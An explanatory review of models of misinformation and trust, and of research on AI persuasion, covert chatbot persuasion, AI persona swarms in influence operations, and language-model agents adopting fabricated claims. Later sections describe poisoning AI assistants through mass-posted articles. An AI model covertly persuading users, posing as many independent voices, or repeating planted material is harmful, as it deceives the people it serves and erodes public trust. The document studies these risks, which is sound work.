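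The odds formula for the bandit model shows how this happens. Suppose B works 55 percent of the time and 20 scientists each try it on ten patients per round. About 26 percent of these studies will have more failures than successes, which gives the propagandist about five to share each round. The exponent in the formula, successes minus failures, averages +1 for all studies but about −3 for the ones he picks. The studies he shares add up to about −16 per round. A policy maker who also listens to ten of the scientists gets +10 from them on average, for a total of −6, which cuts her odds on the truth by about two thirds every round. She would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists for those odds to rise on average.

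Larger studies would leave the propagandist with fewer misleading results. With 100 patients per study, only about 13 percent of studies would mislead, and the average study would contribute +10. Listening to just two scientists would then be enough to outweigh everything he could find. Weatherall and colleagues likewise found in simulations that policy makers did better when studies were larger, when B was much better than A, and when they listened to more scientists. Policy makers often did worse when the field had more scientists but they still listened to the same number, because the propagandist then had more misleading studies to choose from.

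Part of the propagandist's power comes from repetition, since a policy maker may hear a bad result from him as well as from the scientist who found it. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic because repeating a finding tends to increase its impact. When they prevented double counting, the pattern was similar but the propagandist was weaker. In the example above, listening to nine scientists would then be enough, instead of 16.

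They also modelled a propagandist who ran his own honest studies and published only the ones that went against B. He did best by making the studies as small as possible. If he can afford 1,000 patients, he can run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the failures, so that B will seem never to work. But when many scientists are running small studies of a hard problem, sharing what they have already published is often more effective, as well as cheaper and less risky. Weatherall and colleagues think outright fraud is not worth it for a propagandist, though that depends on how much it costs to fabricate evidence and how likely the forger is to get caught.

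Someone can bias what people see without meaning to mislead them. In another version of the model, policy makers got all their information from a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side every round. They still moved towards the truth, because the results in favour of B were stronger on average, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random. Balanced reporting never made their beliefs more accurate than random selection did.

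Weatherall and colleagues claim only that their simulations show selective sharing could have delayed action on smoking, and they rely on the historical record to argue that it did. Other factors may also have contributed, since cigarettes were part of everyday life and the industry gave money to politicians. Their model also complicates Zollman's finding that slower agreement can help scientists avoid a shared mistake, because if a propagandist is succeeding, a longer scientific debate gives him more time to mislead people outside science.

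Discounting evidence by its average reliability, r, does not protect an agent from someone who selects which accurate results to share. Everything he shares is accurate, so r is 1, and an agent who matches her trust to r will believe all of it. To correct for his selection, she would need to know how he chose the results or see the ones he left out.

A campaign can also do harm without favouring either side. In *Flooding the Zone*, Hahn, Assaad and Schöppl (2025) simulated ten agents who pooled ten useful pieces of evidence by passing on one randomly chosen item at a time. The researchers then added as many as 90 irrelevant items. The time until everyone had all the useful evidence grew linearly with the number of irrelevant items, and the effect was stronger in larger networks. When the researchers stopped the discussion after 50 steps, as an election might, the agents who had faced more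 irrelevant material held less accurate and more divided beliefs. The agents updated perfectly on everything they received, but some had not received all the useful evidence by the time the discussion stopped.

### Trust that never changes

False reports can cause error or delay in these simulations, but none of the simulations allows distrust to reinforce itself. Ball and colleagues set the community's reliability, and how agents respond to it, at the start of each run. Fully trusting agents never grow suspicious, however much their colleagues' reports conflict, and discounting agents never become more suspicious than they were at the start. The policy makers believe the propagandist throughout. Honest agents don't stop reporting when nobody listens, and nobody starts lying because others do.

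The discounting agents also have an advantage over real people because they know the correct value of r. A community that overestimates the number of liars will discount good evidence, and *Ignorance in Social Networks* suggests through simulations that it will then take longer to agree on the truth.

People can instead try to work out who is reliable. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers who hear from many scientists could sometimes spot a biased source because its results look different from everyone else's. This would take a very long time in Ball and colleagues' simulated communities, because B is barely better than A. Suppose an agent already knows that B is better and thinks a colleague is equally likely to be honest or to be reversing her results. On average, the agent would need to see reports on about 374,000 of that colleague's patients, or nearly 6,000 rounds, before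 the evidence favoured the right answer about her by 20 to 1. Most communities had settled on a drug long before that. Agents who don't yet know which drug is better would find this even harder, since they would have to judge both the drugs and their colleagues from the same reports.

Models can behave quite differently when trust responds to experience. In *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026), trust falls as people encounter misinformation. A temporary surge lowers trust and draws attention towards more misinformation, and the community moves into a lower-trust state that tends to sustain itself.

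## What does AI add to persuasion and false evidence?

The bandit model does not distinguish false reports by who or what produced them, so AI matters only if it changes a quantity in the models, and it could change four. Easier forgery could lower reliability. Skilled persuasion could increase the weight that listeners give to a report. An operator who speaks through many AI personas can make one source look like dozens, so that listeners count the same evidence repeatedly. Finally, a chatbot that millions of people consult has a central position, and in the simulations by Ball and colleagues, a few unreliable members in such positions did disproportionate damage.

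### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In three of the experiments, the partner argued for a position on a UK policy issue, and participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation.

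In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people about 14 points on average, compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political. World-championship debaters, who could research the issues in advance and win bonuses of £1,000, moved people 6 points less than the AI did. In the third experiment, professional canvassers, most of whom had held thousands of such conversations, moved people 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than the AI did. In the fourth, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for for years. Compared with the control group, they gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking to the AI.

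The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When limited to roughly human speed and length, the AI did no better than coached debaters. The limits cut the checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

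False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to think that the partner had lied. They behaved rather like the fully trusting agents in the simulations. On this evidence, stronger persuasion means that people receive more reports in the same time, whatever their quality. Because participants seldom noticed the false claims, those claims gave them little reason to become more suspicious.

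Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. Anyone using AI to persuade the public would first have to get people into such conversations.

### A chatbot that argues while it helps

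Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, that millions of people now use chatbots to find and interpret information, often in place of a search engine. Whoever controls a popular chatbot could try to exploit this. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those insertions were easy to spot, but a subtler attempt to influence users might not be.

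Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler form of persuasion. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states used it for four weeks. The researchers then randomly divided the voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. One of these two groups then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

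Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from chance, but a finer three-question scale showed a small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to its home page to create more openings. Forty percent of the group never saw a mention. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who encountered a covert argument moved only about a fifth as far as those in the open conversation. The covert arguments were brief, typically around 50 words in a conversation about something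 else.

The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. But timing probably explains only part of the gap. Among people who'd had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of a covert argument was still only about two fifths that of the open conversation.

A central member of the simulated email network reports on the disputed question in every round. A chatbot reaches far more people but rarely talks to any of them about a particular question. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the US midterm elections. Only 0.51 percent of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent were requests for advice on how to vote. A chatbot is therefore most central on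 the subjects people bring to it, which seldom include politics.

A determined company might persuade more effectively than this experiment suggests. The researchers told their chatbot to be restrained, and they used only instructions rather than training the underlying model to persuade. But they also chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier. Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, but their trust in it did not measurably fall.

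### Does more false material reach more people?

The shortage of openings fits an older argument about misinformation in general. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand and attention limit how much misinformation people consume, so a larger supply should make little difference. False stories were plentiful and free before generative AI, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of very active users consumed most of them. They differed from other users in their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, and they could already find all the stories they wanted that suited their views. Everyone else mostly relied on a few mainstream outlets. Because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content for the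 net effect to favor misinformation.

By this argument, reliability (r) in the models should describe the reports people receive, not all the reports that exist. If forgers publish ten times as many false articles but people keep reading the same items from the same outlets, r does not change. The volume of AI-written text is therefore a poor guide to r. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI partly or fully generates about 9 percent of US news articles, but an AI-written article can be accurate.

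Later evidence on reach mostly supports the argument. *Don’t Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) found that the large effects many people had predicted for AI in the 2024 elections did not happen, though Simon and Altay made the original argument with a third co-author, so this is hardly an independent check. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a research institute with papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear on it. Its posts reached few people. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. However, investigators can only assess the campaigns they have found,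 which may be the clumsier ones.

Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument has held up less well on persuasion. They expected political messages to keep having small effects because persuasion is difficult, but a 14-point shift after one conversation isn't small, even if it fades. They also set aside as entirely speculative the idea that chatbots might pose as people on social media and form relationships with users before misleading them. Companies and governments have since used AI agents to run fake accounts on a large scale.

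The argument also has limits, which its authors acknowledge. It rests mainly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and it addresses whether people come to believe false stories, not whether they come to trust true ones less. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon, one of the three authors, writes that AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results in the near future, but warns that it could steadily erode trust in institutions.

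### One operator, many voices

In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) that it had shut down two campaigns that used ChatGPT. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that an Iranian network had invented seven Western journalists and used nearly 100 articles. A Russian group had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre's local staff apparently did not know who they were working for, and that much of what it published was their own original research.

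Neither campaign depended only on false statements. Honest research can serve a hidden sponsor, as accurate studies served the tobacco industry. Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) argue in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* that the usual accounts of misinformation miss this kind of deception, which exploits the chains of testimony and certification that normally make a statement trustworthy. The seven journalists also misled readers about how many people were behind the message. Someone who read three of them in three publications would mistake one source for three.

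In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect operators to do this with thousands of personas. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to responses, work across platforms and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts often posted near-identical messages at the same times, which helped platforms find them, but a swarm could avoid that pattern.

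Schroeder and colleagues worry most about manufactured consensus. People often judge what is true or acceptable partly by what others seem to think. A swarm of AI personas could join many separate communities, adopt the slang of each and promote the same idea in all of them, making it appear widely supported. Some real users would then adopt the idea and repeat it. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of pooled judgements to beat those of experts, depends on people judging independently. A thousand personas run by one operator would add no independent judgement.

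Much of this was a forecast when they wrote it, and they describe the harms as conditional ones that may materialise. They could already cite AI-made fakes in the 2024 election campaigns of several countries, fabricated news outlets and laboratory experiments in which AI changed deeply held beliefs. Their main example of a large influence campaign was a 2016 Russian operation on Twitter, which people ran without generative AI. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

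Since then, investigators have observed operations that resemble swarms. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times* into campaigns by Chinese and Iranian state-backed groups and two private Israeli firms. Their AI agents ran thousands of fake accounts, and US officials said the agents handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. One of the firms, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts for agents to control, though only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. Its co-founder said this was defensive research and the agents had little success boosting engagement.

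Operators can now run many personas with little human work. People may mistake these personas for a real majority and change their minds as a result, but this is still a forecast. So is Schroeder and colleagues' further prediction that people who learn how much online speech comes from AI will lose trust in one another and retreat into private groups.

### What is agreement worth?

Agreement among sources is much stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose ten accounts all say that a claim is true, and each would say so with probability 2/3 if the claim is true and 1/3 if it is false. One account's statement then doubles the odds that the claim is true. If the ten accounts are independent, their agreement multiplies the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. If one operator writes for all ten and is as reliable as a single ordinary source, their agreement only doubles the odds.

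A reader usually cannot be sure which case she is in. Let s be the probability, before she hears from the accounts, that they are really one source. The factor by which their agreement should multiply her odds is then

((1 − s) × (2/3)^10 + s × 2/3) / ((1 − s) × (1/3)^10 + s × 1/3)

| Suspicion that the ten are one source (s) | Factor by which their agreement multiplies the odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
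| 0.1% | 51 |
| 1% | 7.1 |
| 10% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 2 |

A 1 percent suspicion that a single source is behind all ten accounts removes nearly all of their agreement's value as evidence. Ten independent sources would all endorse a false claim only once in 59,049 cases, while a single source behind ten accounts would do so once in three. So if the claim is false, a single source is a far more likely explanation for what she has heard, even though she initially thought it improbable.

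The exact factor depends on how often sources endorse claims. If each would endorse a true claim 90 percent of the time and a false one 45 percent of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds by about 73 at a 1 percent suspicion of a hidden operator. Unanimity is less surprising at these rates, so it is a weaker sign of such an operator. With the original numbers, additional agreement eventually weakens the evidence. At a 1 percent suspicion, six agreeing sources multiply the odds by about 20, ten by about 7 and twenty by about 2.1.

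All of this can happen without any fake accounts. Suppose the ten are honest strangers, the claim is true, and the reader begins with a credence of 0.1. If she has no suspicion, their agreement raises her credence to 0.99. If she has a 1 percent suspicion that they are a swarm, it rises only to 0.44. Her caution is reasonable, since she cannot tell honest strangers from a swarm, but it keeps her from believing a true claim. This differs from the general discounting that Ball and colleagues modelled, because she still gives a single account its full weight. She loses the extra assurance that people normally get from hearing the same thing from many others.

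Her suspicion can also reinforce itself, because even honest agreement can make her trust the group less. If she began with a credence of 0.5 in a claim, hearing ten accounts agree on it should raise her suspicion that they are one source from 1 percent to about 37 percent. When the same ten next agree about something else, that will multiply her odds by only about 2.1.

In this example, some disagreement among the sources should make her more confident in the claim than unanimous agreement would. Ten independent sources of this quality would all endorse a true claim less than 2 percent of the time. If seven endorse it and three reject it, they cannot all be repeating one source, and the result multiplies her odds by 16, more than twice as much as unanimous agreement would. But an operator can script disagreement too. IntelEye's accounts, for example, posted material both for and against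 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

Sources can also lose their independence without any deception. If ten friends ask the same chatbot the same question and repeat its answer, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than the chatbot's answer alone.

### Simulations with language-model agents

The agents in the bandit model follow a formula. In two studies from October 2026, researchers replaced them with language models, which read messages and decide what to accept.

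In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) usually placed six agents in a network. One, the fabricator, had instructions to promote a false claim about something that does not exist. The other five were not told to favour the claim. In each of ten rounds, the agents read messages from their neighbours, searched a small simulated web, stated whether they accepted the claim and saved a summary to memory. Any agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could then find.

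The researchers tested ten models on 540 false claims. Each model accepted at most 9 percent of the claims when asked about them directly. After ten rounds of interaction, acceptance among the five honest agents ranged from 34 to 96 percent, depending on the model and the network. In another test, the researchers removed the fabricator after round five, and by round ten acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point. Its articles were still on the web, and the agents it had convinced kept their memories.

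Adding fabricators made little difference. Among five honest agents, acceptance was 84.4 percent with one fabricator and 88.5 percent with five. The share of liars mattered far more in the simulations by Ball and colleagues, probably because honest agents there ran their own tests of the drug, which gave them accurate results to weigh against the lies. The honest agents in this study had nothing to test, and the simulated web initially contained nothing about the invented subject, so everything they read about it came from a fabricator or from agents that already accepted the claim.

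In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) first measured how many peers it takes to convince an agent. They gave a small language model a prediction, such as tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the prediction. The probability of acceptance stayed low up to a certain number of peers, then rose steeply. A plausible prediction needed support from about three experts, or from more than nine peers whom the prompt described as unreliable.

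They then connected 30 such agents, made some of them believers and let the belief spread. An average of 67 percent of agents ended up believing in a clustered network, where an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of one another, compared with 43 percent in a random network with the same number of links. A second model and a second type of prediction gave smaller differences in the same direction. Clustering helps the belief spread because an agent needs several believing neighbours before it adopts the belief, and a few early believers in a cluster are likely to share the same neighbours. The agents also repeat the mistake from the previous calculation by counting each believing neighbour as a separate endorsement, even though believers in a cluster have often convinced one another.

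Yu and colleagues found that for most models the shape of the network hardly affected how many agents finally accepted a claim. This is compatible with Banerjee and Moghaddas's result. Yu's agents could all search the same web, so a claim could reach an agent without passing through its neighbours. Banerjee and Moghaddas also chose claims of borderline plausibility, since very plausible claims spread everywhere and very implausible ones do not spread.

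### Can these agents stand in for people?

Unlike the agents in the bandit model, language-model agents respond to the content of a claim and the description of its source. Some of their behaviour also matches what researchers have seen in people. Banerjee and Moghaddas cite an online experiment by the sociologist Damon Centola, published in 2010, which found that a behaviour spread further through clustered networks of people than through random ones. Later work found that clustered networks have this advantage only when people rarely adopt a behaviour without reinforcement and very often adopt it with reinforcement.

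The choice of model affected the results more than almost anything else in these studies. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, average acceptance was 35 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 94.5 percent for Qwen3-32B, on the same claims and in the same networks. The results don't show which model is closer to a human community. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool.

Prompts also matter, since Banerjee and Moghaddas could make an agent accept almost any claim, or none at all, by changing the description of its personality. In their standard prompt, they told the agent that it tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false. That comes close to instructing it to have a threshold, so the threshold they measured is weak evidence that people have one. The threshold did move with the plausibility of the claim and the reliability of the source,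 which may still be informative.

The agents also lack people's main protection against influence campaigns, which is that people are usually doing something else. An agent reads every message it receives and gives a verdict in every round, but many people in the experiment by Velez and colleagues went eight weeks without seeing the argument once. Each simulation also covers only one claim, so agents never learn that a peer misled them about an earlier one. The simulations can therefore show a community agreeing on a falsehood, but distrust has little chance to develop in them.

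False content can also mislead AI systems, which people increasingly rely on to get information from the web. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation which found that paid services had posted promotional articles across the web for a smart wristband that did not exist, and that several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI companies will collect the text and train their models on it. A forger who uses this method needs hardly any readers, because AI assistants repeat the false claim to people who ask them for advice. People's limited attention protects them much less from such a claim than from an article they would never have opened.

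## When does falling trust become a collapse?

Trust can fall gradually or collapse. In a gradual decline, each increase in false material lowers trust a little, and trust recovers when the false material goes away. At a tipping point, a small further increase moves the community to a different stable state, such as general disbelief. Such a collapse can also show hysteresis, meaning that removing the extra false material does not bring trust back. Waiting to act is therefore riskier near a tipping point than in a gradual decline, because the lost trust may not return.

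In the simulations of false reports, honest agents keep reporting even when nobody listens. The classic model in which honest sources leave is an economic model of the used-car market.

### How bad cars drive out good ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, offered an explanation of why a car loses so much value as soon as it leaves the showroom. An owner soon learns whether her car is a "lemon", American slang for a bad car. Buyers cannot tell before they buy, so good and bad used cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. Buyers then find mostly lemons and offer even less.

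Akerlof gives an example in which this process destroys the whole market. The quality of the cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values her car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so both could gain from every sale. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars with quality above 0.75 stop selling too, and the average car is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of its price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

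Whether the market collapses depends on details such as the quality of the worst car. If that were 0.5 instead of 0, and buyers had enough money, the price would settle at 1.5 and two thirds of the cars would sell. The market would survive, but it would be smaller and the cars sold would be worse than if buyers could judge quality for themselves.

Akerlof applied the same idea to dishonesty in general. Cheats cost their customers money, and they also drive away honest business. An honest seller can do little about this when buyers judge sellers as a group, because her honesty benefits the whole group and hardly improves her own sales. Guarantees, brand names and professional licences help because they let buyers judge sellers individually.

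### Could it be rational to disbelieve everything digital?

A similar problem arises when people cannot tell genuine recordings and documents from synthetic ones. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that courts, banks, newsrooms and election offices rely on evidence that used to be expensive to fake. In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a case in which an employee transferred large sums after fraudsters faked a video meeting with senior colleagues. People can now also generate receipts that pass a quick inspection.

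As forgery gets cheaper, a realistic video or receipt becomes weaker evidence, and honest people have to spend more time and money proving what happened. Ferrara calls this burden an "epistemic tax". He concludes that societies may rationally come to discount digital evidence altogether, which would also help guilty people dismiss genuine evidence.

In *Industrialized Deception*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) restate Ferrara's claim as a prediction that societies will discount all digital evidence, and call the result a market failure. Ferrara himself is more cautious. He offers no formal model, so he does not establish when a rising tax would become a collapse.

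A condition from biology helps in assessing this claim. Animals generally stop responding to a signal when the harm from false signals outweighs the benefit from true ones. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) gives the example of insects that cannot tell flowers with pollen from imitations without any. If visiting an imitation wastes only a moment, the insects should keep visiting even when imitations outnumber real flowers. If the imitation is a carnivorous plant, a few may be enough to make them avoid all such flowers.

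Suppose that a share T of videos is genuine, that acting on a genuine one brings a benefit b, and that acting on a fake does harm c. Acting on unchecked videos does more good than harm on average if T × b is greater than (1 − T) × c, which means that T must be greater than c / (b + c). If acting on a fake does nine times as much harm as acting on a genuine video does good, people should stop acting on unchecked videos once fewer than 90 percent are genuine. If it does only a ninth as much harm, the threshold falls to 10 percent.

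A bank should therefore stop accepting a face on a screen as authorisation long before television viewers have reason to ignore news footage. People who discount video rationally would do so first where mistakes do the most harm, and later in other uses. They could still pay to check the items that matter most to them.

### A small model of honest sources leaving

A simple model can show how the departure of honest sources makes trust either decline gradually or collapse. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data about any real community.

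Let trust, T, equal the share of circulating material that is genuine. Each honest source has a cost of contributing, such as the time it takes to report a story, and contributes only if trust is high enough to cover that cost. Let H be the honest supply, as a share of the most that honest sources could produce, and let a be the amount of synthetic material on the same scale. In each round, people see what is circulating and adjust their trust:

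new T = H / (H + a)

Honest sources then decide whether to contribute at the new level of trust.

If sources' costs range evenly from 0 to 1, H equals T. For instance, when trust is 0.6, 60 percent of sources can cover their costs. Trust stops changing when T = T / (T + a), which gives T = 1 − a. Trust therefore falls smoothly as synthetic material increases and recovers when it decreases, as long as some trust is left.

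Now suppose that more of the sources have high costs, so that H equals T². At a trust level of 0.6, only 36 percent of them contribute. Trust can then come to rest at zero, with no honest supply at all, or at

T = (1 ± √(1 − 4a)) / 2

The higher of these two values is a stable level of trust. The lower one is a threshold below which trust keeps falling until it reaches zero.

| Synthetic material (a) | Resting trust if H = T | Resting trust if H = T² | Collapse threshold if H = T² |
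|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.26 | 0.74 | 0 | None: trust always collapses |

When H = T² and a = 0.16, trust settles at 0.8. If a scandal lowers it to 0.25, enough honest sources remain for trust to recover. If the scandal lowers it to 0.19, so many honest sources leave that the genuine share falls to 0.18, then to 0.17, and within eight rounds to less than 0.01. Such deep suspicion was unwarranted at first, since 80 percent of the material was genuine, but it became justified because it drove out the honest sources.

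Above a = 0.25, no positive level of trust can last. If synthetic material later falls back to a = 0.1, a community that has collapsed stays at zero trust, while one that never collapsed has a trust level of 0.89. To recover, the collapsed community would first need something to raise its trust above about 0.11, so that enough honest sources found it worthwhile to return.

### What decides between decline and collapse?

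The outcome depends on how strongly honest sources react to distrust. A small fall from a resting level of trust, T, reinforces itself if each 1 percent fall in trust reduces honest supply, H, by more than 1 / (1 − T) percent. This threshold is 5 percent when T is 0.8 and 2 percent when T is 0.5. If H = T, honest supply falls by 1 percent, so there is no tipping point. If H = T², it falls by about 2 percent, so trust cannot rest between zero and 0.5.

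A few committed sources can remove the tipping point. Suppose 5 percent of honest supply continues regardless of trust, out of conviction or because it is subsidized, and the rest follows the T² rule. Trust still falls steeply, from about 0.6 to 0.2 as a rises from 0.26 to 0.35, but it recovers when a falls again. In this model, a committed share of about 3.6 percent is enough to remove the tipping point.

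Whether trust collapses also depends on how forgers react to distrust. Atencia-Linares and Artiga point out that forgers, too, need people to trust the signal, because nobody benefits from copying a signal that everyone ignores. If synthetic supply shrinks in proportion to trust, from a to a × T, trust in the community with H = T² settles at 1 − a and has no tipping point. But some forgers want confusion rather than belief, and distrust would not discourage them. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, describes propaganda that spreads incompatible stories, which may leave people hesitant to believe anything.

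Surveys of how much people trust what they see could not show which version of the model is closer to reality. At a = 0.1, resting trust is 0.90 if H = T and 0.89 if H = T², but only the second community can collapse. Researchers would need to know how many honest contributors, such as freelance reporters or product reviewers, give up when trust in their kind of work falls, and whether forgers give up too. A scandal that hit one review site but not a similar one could provide a natural test. Researchers would also need to know what share of the material people receive is genuine.

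Slowing recovery from scandals could warn of a collapse. If H = T², about 40 percent of the trust lost in a small scandal is still missing one round later when a = 0.16, and about 80 percent when a = 0.24. If H = T, the figures are only 16 and 24 percent. A community that took longer and longer to recover from similar scandals would therefore have more reason to worry than one with low but steady trust.

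Ferrara proposes other measurements, including the share of widely seen media with a verifiable origin, the time a community takes to agree on whether an item is authentic, and the effort that checking requires. These would help track the epistemic tax. To detect an approaching collapse, researchers would also have to count the honest sources who leave.

Trust also changes in other models, but through different feedbacks. In *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, as in the T² version, a temporary shock can do lasting damage, but the feedback works through the audience's attention rather than through honest sources leaving. In Olsson's simulations, each agent judges every source separately, so distrust can grow between two camps while each camp still trusts its own members.

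In the small model, everyone judges all material by a single average, as Akerlof's buyers do with used cars. This is probably the model's least realistic assumption. Readers can recognise a newspaper's name, and if they turn to outlets they already trust, a collapse of trust in unfamiliar material does not have to spread to them.

### Do recordings keep people honest?

Philosophers disagree about whether deepfakes, which are video or audio recordings fabricated with machine learning, could cause a collapse. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, worries less that people will believe fakes than that they will stop believing genuine recordings. Recordings can correct false testimony, as when a White House tape exposed President Richard Nixon's part in the Watergate cover-up, but Rini thinks their more important effect is to encourage accurate testimony. People who describe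 a public event have a reason to be accurate because they know somebody may have filmed it. They would lose that reason if people could dismiss any recording as a fake.

In her argument, people who no longer fear exposure may start lying instead of going silent, a feedback that the small model leaves out. Suppose H = T and every honest source who gives up produces the same amount of false material instead. The total is then always 1 + a, so the genuine share in each round is the previous one divided by 1 + a. At a = 0.16, trust falls by about 14 percent per round and never settles above zero. The assumption is extreme, since most people have other reasons to be honest, but it shows that trust can decline gradually into general disbelief without passing a tipping point.

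Rini fears that people will suddenly lose faith in recordings after a few public disputes over whether a video is real, and will then gradually become less careful about what they say.

People have known for decades that photographs can be doctored, and no such crisis has followed. Rini's explanation is that video has served as a check on doubtful photographs, so trust in photographs may already have weakened without much visible effect. She also thinks fast, easy forgery would undermine corroboration. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and claimed that no camera had captured the incident. Journalists then found two videos of it from different angles. The second video was convincing because nobody could have faked a matching one so quickly.

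*The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020) analyses the problem by how much information a video carries. Harris explains the idea with coral snakes, whose stripes are a sign that they are venomous, but a less reliable sign where harmless king snakes have similar stripes. In the same way, a video of a politician insulting voters is strong evidence that she did so only if the video would be unlikely to exist otherwise.

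Suppose the video would exist with probability 0.5 if she insulted them and 0.001 if she did not. Seeing it multiplies the odds that she did by 500, which raises a credence from 0.1 to 0.98. If easier forgery increases the second probability to 0.05, seeing the video multiplies the odds by only 10, and the credence rises from 0.1 to 0.53.

In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis says that cheap and easy fakes would make videos no better as evidence than drawings. A video remains some evidence as long as it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. This comparison supports a gradual loss of value rather than a sudden one, and nothing in it makes the loss reinforce itself.

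*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) objects that both the hopes and the fears about recordings overstate the importance of the technology. In Habgood-Coote's view, people can rely on a news photograph because photographers and editors follow norms against deceptive manipulation and punish those who break them. Deceptive deepfakes violate these norms and so make recordings less reliable, but he considers this a change of degree, since people have always broken the norms to some extent.

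He supports this with the history of photography. In 1869, after a scandal over supposed photographs of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could still trust a photograph. Two years later, the photographer Eugène Appert used actors, pasted-on heads and retouching to fake scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. Faking was also common in American newspapers around the end of the century. Trust grew later, as news photographers built a professional identity around accuracy and began to use "faker" as an insult.

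Some of Habgood-Coote's evidence is out of date. He cited crude deepfakes of the Ukrainian and Russian presidents from 2022 as a sign that convincing ones were hard to make, but Ferrara says convincing synthetic video now costs almost nothing to produce. The argument about norms does not depend on how hard deepfakes are to make, and the history is good evidence that a profession can build trust after widespread faking. It is weaker evidence that today's norms will hold, because the change took decades and newspapers could dismiss dishonest photographers but have no such power over anonymous forgers.

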